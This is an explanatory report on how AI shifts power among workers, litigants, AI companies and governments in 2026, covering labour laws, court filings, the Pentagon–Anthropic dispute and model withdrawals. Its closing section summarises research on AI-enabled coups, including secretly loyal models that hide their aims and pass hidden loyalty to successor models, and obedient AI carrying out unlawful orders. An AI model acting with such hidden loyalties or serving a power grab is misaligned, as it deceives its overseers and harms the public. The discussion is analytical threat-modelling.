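California's legislature passed its first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in September 2025. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and from using them to punish workers for unionizing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It also covered hiring and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to notice requirements for "even the most innocuous tools" and said the bill did not directly address misuse.

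A year later, on September 30, 2026, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, along with three related bills that Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes.

| Law | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Using an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker | No decisions by software alone; if the employer relies mainly on software, a human must confirm the decision with other information |
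| SB 951 | A mass layoff, relocation or closure that already requires advance notice, if automation is a substantial cause of the job losses | The notice must include information about AI |
| AB 1883 | AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system | Limits on such surveillance |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms | A general ban |

Under SB 947, the person who confirms a dismissal might look at a manager's evaluation or a personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on AI, describe the data the system used, and name a person who can explain the decision.

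The word "primarily" matters because an employer can say that a manager made the decision and the software only advised, and the worker would need internal records to prove otherwise. A manager who has to confirm fifty dismissals in an afternoon may also approve them all without much thought. But the duty to consult other evidence makes a careless approval easier to challenge than if the manager only had to sign. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both SB 947 and SB 951, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

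These laws do more about supervision than about employers needing fewer workers. SB 951 addresses replacement, but it only requires employers to provide information, and only in a large layoff. If the Burning Glass researchers are right that jobs are missing mostly because companies aren't hiring, many of those losses would never trigger a notice. Some other recent California laws restrict replacement directly. Merchant reports that one stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human. Both apply to public institutions, so the state is in effect limiting itself.

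### Staff at the AI companies

The strike example leaves out scarce specialists, including the people who build AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left OpenAI barely able to operate, and Altman was back within days.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Such automation could eventually remove the leverage that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. But the letter was a request to the government, and signing it did not reduce the employers' output, so it is weak evidence of how much the companies still need the signers.

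OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October was a more direct conflict. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

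Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without the evidence from the investigation. In both, rare skills did not protect three individuals, although an earlier threat by 700 people had forced the company to back down. Neither side has said that AI took over the researchers' work, so the case does not show AI weakening staff.

Employees also have a kind of power that the strike example leaves out, because they know what happens inside a company and can tell outsiders. If AI agents did most of the safety testing, fewer people would know about a problem and be able to report it, just as a government with fewer officials has fewer who can refuse an order.

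### How AI can strengthen workers

AI can also increase what an employer loses when someone leaves. A developer who produces twice as much with AI is harder to do without if the company has a use for the extra work and others can't easily learn to do the same. The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found supports this for now, since cheap AI makes the remaining human steps more valuable. Workers who control those steps may be able to demand higher pay.

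Automated management also has some advantages for workers. Software applies rules that a court can examine, whereas a human supervisor can favor friends or hold a grudge without leaving a trace. The couriers in Bologna could show that Deliveroo's system treated a strike like any other absence. Workers need access to such evidence, so the EU's rules on information matter as much as its rule on human decisions.

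Workers could also leave and compete with their old employer, since AI lets a small team do more. The evidence for this is weak so far, because many of the new apps that Demirer and colleagues counted presumably attracted few customers.

AI may also create enough new jobs to keep workers' threat to quit credible. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that the growing occupations could pay more on average. But it also projects that about 11 million workers will have to leave shrinking occupations, and that only about one in seven of them could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. A shortage of nurses gives an office clerk little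 bargaining power if the clerk lacks the time and money to become one.

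## Individuals with AI, and institutions that relied on effort as a filter

AI can make a developer harder to replace, and it can also give people more power in dealing with institutions outside their workplace, such as courts, councils and academic conferences. Many of these institutions can handle only a limited number of requests, but they rarely needed a formal limit because writing a lawsuit or a research paper took so much effort that most people never tried. A language model can now do much of that writing in minutes, while the number of judges and reviewers has hardly changed.

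The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had this problem as early as February 2023. Shah and Levy (2026) recount in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the magazine received five times its usual number of stories, and that its editor blamed AI and temporarily stopped accepting submissions.

### How effort limits demand

Shah and Levy describe the filter with a simple model of lawsuits. People sue if they expect to gain more than suing costs them, and without a lawyer the main cost is their own time. Suppose a customer has a 10 percent chance of winning $10,000 from a bank, so the case is worth $1,000 on average. The fee for a federal lawsuit is $405. If the paperwork takes 60 hours and the customer values an hour at $20, the total cost is $1,605 and the customer doesn't sue. If AI cuts the work to 6 hours, the cost falls to $525 and the customer sues. The claim is no stronger, and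 the judge needs just as long to read it.

Effort was never a good test of merit, because it stopped people who had strong claims but little time or education and let through stubborn people with weak ones. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, points out that people never pursue most of their legal claims because getting to court is too hard. AI could let many more people pursue their claims, but Arbel warns that a loss in the quality of justice might offset the gain in access.

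### Twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In November 2026, STOC's public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If each paper were read by three of the 99 members of the selection committee, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with 24 before, although outside reviewers share the work.

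STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. These people may be unable to answer basic questions about their results, which defeats much of the purpose of a conference where researchers meet. The committee also expects more mediocre papers, because people in the field used to hold back their weaker work knowing STOC's standards, and newcomers may not know them.

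For 2027 the committee therefore limited each author to five papers and made each submission more work. Authors must post their papers publicly under their own names, and for each paper one of them must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treats a paper without a video as withdrawn and allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* makes human authors fully responsible for the contents and requires them to disclose any substantial use.

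The committee calls these rules experiments. It had forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and the list exceeded that even with the cap, though the number may fall because the videos were due two weeks after the papers. A cap on papers per person doesn't limit how many people submit. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. According to ICLR, people who had never published at a major conference in the field could submit only one. ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

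The video is harder to get around because it takes a person's time for every paper. But nobody asks questions during a recording, so an author could recite an explanation that AI wrote. The new rules may also favor people the field already knows. Reviewers who see an unfamiliar name may read the paper less generously, and ICLR openly gives newcomers less room.

Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and about as good as what major theory conferences publish, is becoming more common. Rejecting the bad papers may therefore not be enough, and the committee may have to choose among good ones on other grounds, such as whether the authors understand them. The list doesn't show how much of the growth comes from newcomers and how much from established researchers who now write faster.

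### Lawsuits without lawyers

A federal court cannot limit everyone to five lawsuits or turn people away because it is busy. Shah and Levy studied how often people represented themselves in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11 percent for most of two decades, then rose to 14.5 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and to 16.8 percent the following year.

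| Self-represented cases | Before ChatGPT | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (second quarter of 2025) |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | about 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Docket entries are the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court records in a case. The last four rows cover only cases that ended within 180 days, so slower cases may have turned out differently.

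Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was largest in areas where much of the work is explaining clearly what happened, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the new cases probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued, rather than from clients who dropped their lawyers.

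Some of these people got settlements. The number reached within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement may be small, but it means a company or agency had to respond to someone it might otherwise have ignored. Outright wins are still so rare that Levy, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, called it "sort of unclear" whether people are getting more justice.

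Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in a separate analysis and then looked for signs of AI in complaints under civil rights and several other federal laws. Those with such signs cited more legal authorities and came more often from first-time filers. But 61.1 percent of them ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and their filers won no more often. A chatbot may encourage people whom a lawyer would have talked out of suing. The people who relied on AI may also have had weaker cases to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made their cases worse.

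### How much of the rise comes from AI

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no group without it for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship explains the rise at least as well. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay a credit card bill get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The response also blames the Trump administration for gutting agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public, leaving people to sue on their own.

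Those cuts cannot explain the start of the rise, because the share had already reached 14.5 percent before Trump returned to office. Hardship is a stronger alternative explanation, but it fits defendants in debt cases better than the plaintiffs who account for the growth. Shah and Levy describe self-representation as stable throughout the last deep recession, while the Georgetown response finds a rise from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012 in the same data. If the response is right, a bad economy can cause much of such an increase without AI.

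The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019, some written by lawyers and some not. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18 percent of those from early 2026. The Georgetown response objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing. The single flagged complaint from the earlier years partly answers this objection, since it suggests the detector rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI.

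AI-text detectors can give very different results depending on how researchers set them up. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers therefore calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined there. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar result for San Francisco. Both results exclude debt collection cases. AI probably contributed to the rise in lawsuits, but how much is unknown.

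### The other side has AI too

Courts have coped so far. Self-represented cases take no longer to finish than before the pandemic, even though the docket entries they generate in each court had risen 158 percent by mid-2025. But only Congress can add federal judges, and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges. British public bodies have a similar problem. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that they are receiving more and longer complaints, which many staff attribute to chatbots, but no extra money to answer them.

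The individual's opponent can also write faster. Docket entries per case rose by 23 percent in cases with lawyers, and Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes. According to the Georgetown response, companies already use AI to file debt collection suits in bulk. They often win by default, meaning the court rules for the company because the person it sued never answered.

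AI can help courts catch mistakes in these cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided by default. In 4 percent, the court should not have ruled for the company, and in 10 percent it should have awarded less. The researchers then tested an AI assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant documents. On the checks that required the most searching, it reduced errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent. A court with such a tool could protect people who never use AI or never reply to the lawsuit.

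### What one person can do alone

Some gains from AI don't depend on anyone's reply. In the fall of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, a task that used to require specialists. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. These results are easier to judge than a lawsuit because a wrong solution usually produces gibberish.

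AI can also help individuals who want to defraud people or break into computer systems. Someone who once needed skilled accomplices may now need fewer, which leaves fewer people who could refuse to help or go to the police.

### Who keeps the gain

An essay in City Journal predicts that individuals and small groups will soon have abilities that only institutions used to have. It also predicts that a small elite will gain the most, while most people become passive and let software make their choices. The essay offers little evidence for this, but access to AI and the ability to reach an audience are already unequal.

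People who depend on a company's chatbot can lose access to it, and companies and governments restrict who may use the strongest models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce this dependence because nobody can take back a copy. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap at six to seven months.

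A three-month lag makes little difference to someone decoding an old letter, but it may matter in a dispute with a company that has the newest model. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, so most people would have to rent access, though they could choose among several suppliers.

The 2026 US midterm elections are a test of what happens when almost anyone can make a political video. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) cites a Poynter count that puts this spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. Ordinary citizens can make similar ads but cannot afford to promote them on that scale. About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Democrats could have used similar tools and may have chosen not to, and the count does not show that the ads won any votes. Fortune's *Political campaigns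 have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of 220 such videos did not disclose the use of AI, so viewers often could not tell how they were made.

Social media gave people more to read but no more time to read it, so the companies that ranked the posts gained much of the power. Many people had expected ordinary users to gain it. In 2006, *Time* named "You" its person of the year, in honor of the millions who were filling sites such as YouTube and Wikipedia. As AI makes lawsuits and papers easier to produce, the people who decide which ones deserve attention may similarly gain power. Judges, at least, have to follow public rules and give reasons, unlike the companies that rank posts.

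The comparison with social media is weaker when a person doesn't need an audience. A post has no effect unless someone sees it, but a tenant who learns from a chatbot that a late fee is unlawful can refuse to pay it, even if the dispute never goes to court.

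## Who may use the strongest models: Washington and the AI companies in 2026

AI companies can decide who uses their strongest models, and in 2026 the US government began to influence those decisions. Withholding a model is like closing a social media account, except that the customer loses an ability, such as finding security flaws in software, rather than an audience.

Companies and governments can both withhold AI. In February Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes, and in June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models from the market.

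### What the Pentagon demanded

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

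In fall 2025 the department demanded new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it would not rule out much.

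The Defense Department cared most about who would decide how the military could use AI, and it objected to giving suppliers that power. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and the next month he told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called to ask for them in real time. The department's objection has some force, because voters cannot replace the head of an AI company as they can a president.

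Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, although the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

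Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump announced on his platform Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within days. More than 100 worried corporate customers contacted Anthropic, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

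Anthropic had limited control over how the military used Claude. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Its two prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical way to enforce. It could influence Claude's behavior through training before delivery, and it could refuse to sign the next contract. But one company's refusal does little to limit a government if a competitor with a similar model accepts the government's terms. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

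### Two laws and two courts

*DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic and that the company had to challenge their use in different courts. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law in the California court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The other law concerns manipulation by "any person", and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use. The two courts reached opposite conclusions within a month.

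In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin relied partly on *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on official coercion. In a memo, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also warned in the memo that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government dropped that argument after Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

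The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it favored regulating AI. The judges also found that the department had notified the company promptly and then heard its objections, as required.

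Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently. One episode the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ, since "any person" covers far more suppliers than "an adversary". But that wording cannot explain why they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin has the stronger argument about the broadest measure, because forbidding every defense contractor to buy anything from a supplier, even for unrelated work, looks like punishment. Keeping the supplier out of military systems may reduce a security risk. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the exclusion from the department's own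 supply chain.

In September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings that favored the executive three times since 2018.

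### A voluntary order and a compulsory withdrawal

While the government was calling Anthropic a security risk in court, it was discussing how to use the company's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April 2026 and offered it to selected partners for cyber defense. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a skill that could also help attackers.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on the strongest AI models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), agencies develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive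 US systems, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help officials choose those partners. The order describes this process as voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

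Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally restrict what leaves the country but can also cover sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside it. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, perhaps because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

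The letter gave no details of the security concern, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They reportedly learned of it from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also makes competing models, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic said it believed the order was a misunderstanding. Both models were available again on July 1, after 19 days.

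OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 during those 19 days. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These delays were short, but unlike OpenAI's customers, who were waiting for a new model, customers who relied on Fable 5 had lost it overnight.

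### Whether this is licensing

The best-known argument that the administration is licensing AI models appeared in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system whose rules the administration has not published. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the reasoning. No single measure amounts to licensing, Conner argues, but together they let the administration set the standard for a new model, influence who gets it first and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so the argument does not come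 only from the administration's usual opponents.

The government's position rests on the text of the order, which says that it creates no licensing requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded from this clause that the order had ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before they go on sale, although the classified tests would be a good foundation for one. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without Congress's authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

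The order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic. The order can therefore be legally voluntary even though export controls are not, and a developer deciding whether to grant an official's request has to consider both. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases show that the administration can delay a release, but they don't establish that every strong model needs its approval. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI.

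Some critics see the withdrawal of Fable 5 as part of the feud with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this explanation, because OpenAI had just made a deal with the Pentagon. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

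Even a legitimate power can be easy to abuse if nobody can see how officials use it. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these models in early August but had not released it when Conner wrote in mid-October. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done this, but outsiders would have no way to find out. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough criterion, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Export rules for computer chips already use public criteria like this, and state laws on frontier developers also have public thresholds.

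### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, the government reportedly tried to influence research that had not yet led to a product. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

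The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies may have turned the NSA down, or the two sides may still be negotiating.

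Keeping such findings quiet for a while makes sense because banks, hospitals and messaging services depend on encryption that takes years to replace, and publishing an attack too early could expose a great deal of private data. But the NSA also has its own interest in secrecy, because it breaks codes and benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others don't. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause at two American companies would not stop a Chinese laboratory from finding the same weakness.

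### Who can see these decisions, and who can appeal

Unlike the platform users in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Anthropic could easily prove that officials had acted against it. The president and the defense secretary had announced their measures on social media, and the company had a signed letter. Lin concluded that the officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Publicizing the measures warned other companies, but it also gave Anthropic evidence for its lawsuit.

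The later decisions were less open, and some would be much harder to challenge. Decisions made under the main export control statute are exempt from most of the usual court review of agency action, though a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. If a company agrees to a government request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

| Decision | What the public could see | Possible challenge |
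|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | Trump's and Hegseth's posts; the internal memo emerged in court | Anthropic sued in two courts |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's announcement, with few details of the reasons | Mostly constitutional claims |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's announcement, but no published criteria | No known order to challenge |
| NSA's choice of "covered frontier models" | The procedure, but not the tests or the threshold | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
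| NSA's reported cryptography request | A newspaper report and the companies' statement | No known order to challenge |

Customers have even less recourse than the companies. A business that lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 knew which department was responsible, but the order was addressed to Anthropic, and the business had no obvious way to contest it. The public can't appeal a refusal by an AI company either. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, Americans worried about surveillance would also have had no say in that decision, and they might never have learned how Claude was being used on classified systems.

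The government also has more alternatives than an American AI company, which cannot choose a different government the way the Pentagon chose a different American supplier. Platforms can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* to defend their moderation, but no comparable ruling gives an AI company the right to decide what its government customers may do with a model. Lin protected Anthropic's right to defend its limits in public but left the Pentagon free to buy from a company that sets no such limits.

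## Governments that need fewer people to carry out orders

The Pentagon had mostly moved to other AI suppliers within about four months of its break with Anthropic. Soldiers, clerks and analysts are much harder to replace, and a government that loses too many of them cannot carry out its orders. AI could do these people's work, which is the strongest argument that it differs in kind from social media.

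A ruler who controlled every social media feed could try to persuade officials and soldiers to carry out an unlawful order. But X's algorithm shifted some political opinions by only about five percentage points in seven weeks, so many of them would probably still object. Their objections would matter much less if AI carried out the order instead.

### How rulers could stop depending on people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country.

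1. Every ruler depends on many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, and sometimes they do.
3. AI will become able to do most of their work, including physical work.
4. Governments and armies will replace many of them with AI, some of which will obey a leader even when the leader breaks the law.
5. That leader could then do things that almost everyone opposes.

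An episode from the Watergate scandal supports the claims about dependence and refusal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals alerted the public, and after an outcry Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. He resigned the following August. If an AI system refused such an order, its refusal might not alert anyone.

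It is less obvious that AI would obey a lawbreaking leader. Davidson and colleagues expect courts, legislators and the press to push for government AI that follows the law. But a president is the lawful commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to demand obedience. The army might train its robots to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, people may also disagree about what the law requires. And if a war seems close, the army may deploy the robots before anyone has settled these questions.

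### Seizing power with AI

Davidson and colleagues worry that a coup could rely on AI systems with secret loyalties, as well as on openly obedient ones. A secretly loyal system seems to serve an institution but works for someone else. If AI did most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive could order it to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors, including ones that the army later buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although in 2025 Davidson and colleagues called this deception basic and easy to discover.

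A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for itself. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI takes over AI research, a head start of a few months could put a group far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months. A group with that lead might be able to hack an army's robots, or secretly design and build its own weapons.

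A coup plotter with military machines would not need to control the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with enough obedient machines would not have to overcome that expectation.

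### The arithmetic of refusal

The fewer people a government needs to carry out an unlawful order, the less likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, each of whom independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

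A ruler could also try to lower the refusal rate, for example by controlling what people see on social media. But if propaganda halved the rate to 0.5 percent, the chance that all 1,000 people comply would still be only 0.7 percent. To reach 90 percent through persuasion alone, the ruler would have to cut the refusal rate a hundredfold, so replacing people is far more effective in this example.

The example assumes that nobody who refuses can be replaced. With a 1 percent refusal rate, an average of ten of the 1,000 people would refuse. If the ruler could replace up to 20 of them, the order would be carried out more than 99 percent of the time. Refusal is therefore most likely to stop an order when many people refuse, or when those who refuse hold posts that few others can fill.

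People also don't decide independently. They hear the same news and the same speeches from their commanders, and they watch what their colleagues do. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why troops have stood aside during coups, including fear of bloodshed, a belief that the coup is popular, and confusion about what is happening until it is too late. Any of these can affect a whole army at once.

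Suppose an order looks lawful nine times out of ten, and each person then has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing. The other time in ten, it looks plainly criminal, and the chance rises to 9.1 percent. The average chance is still 1 percent, but the results are very different. The table also includes the extreme case in which either everyone refuses or nobody does.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses: independent decisions | Partly shared judgment | Everyone decides alike |
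|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 33% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 81% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 99% |

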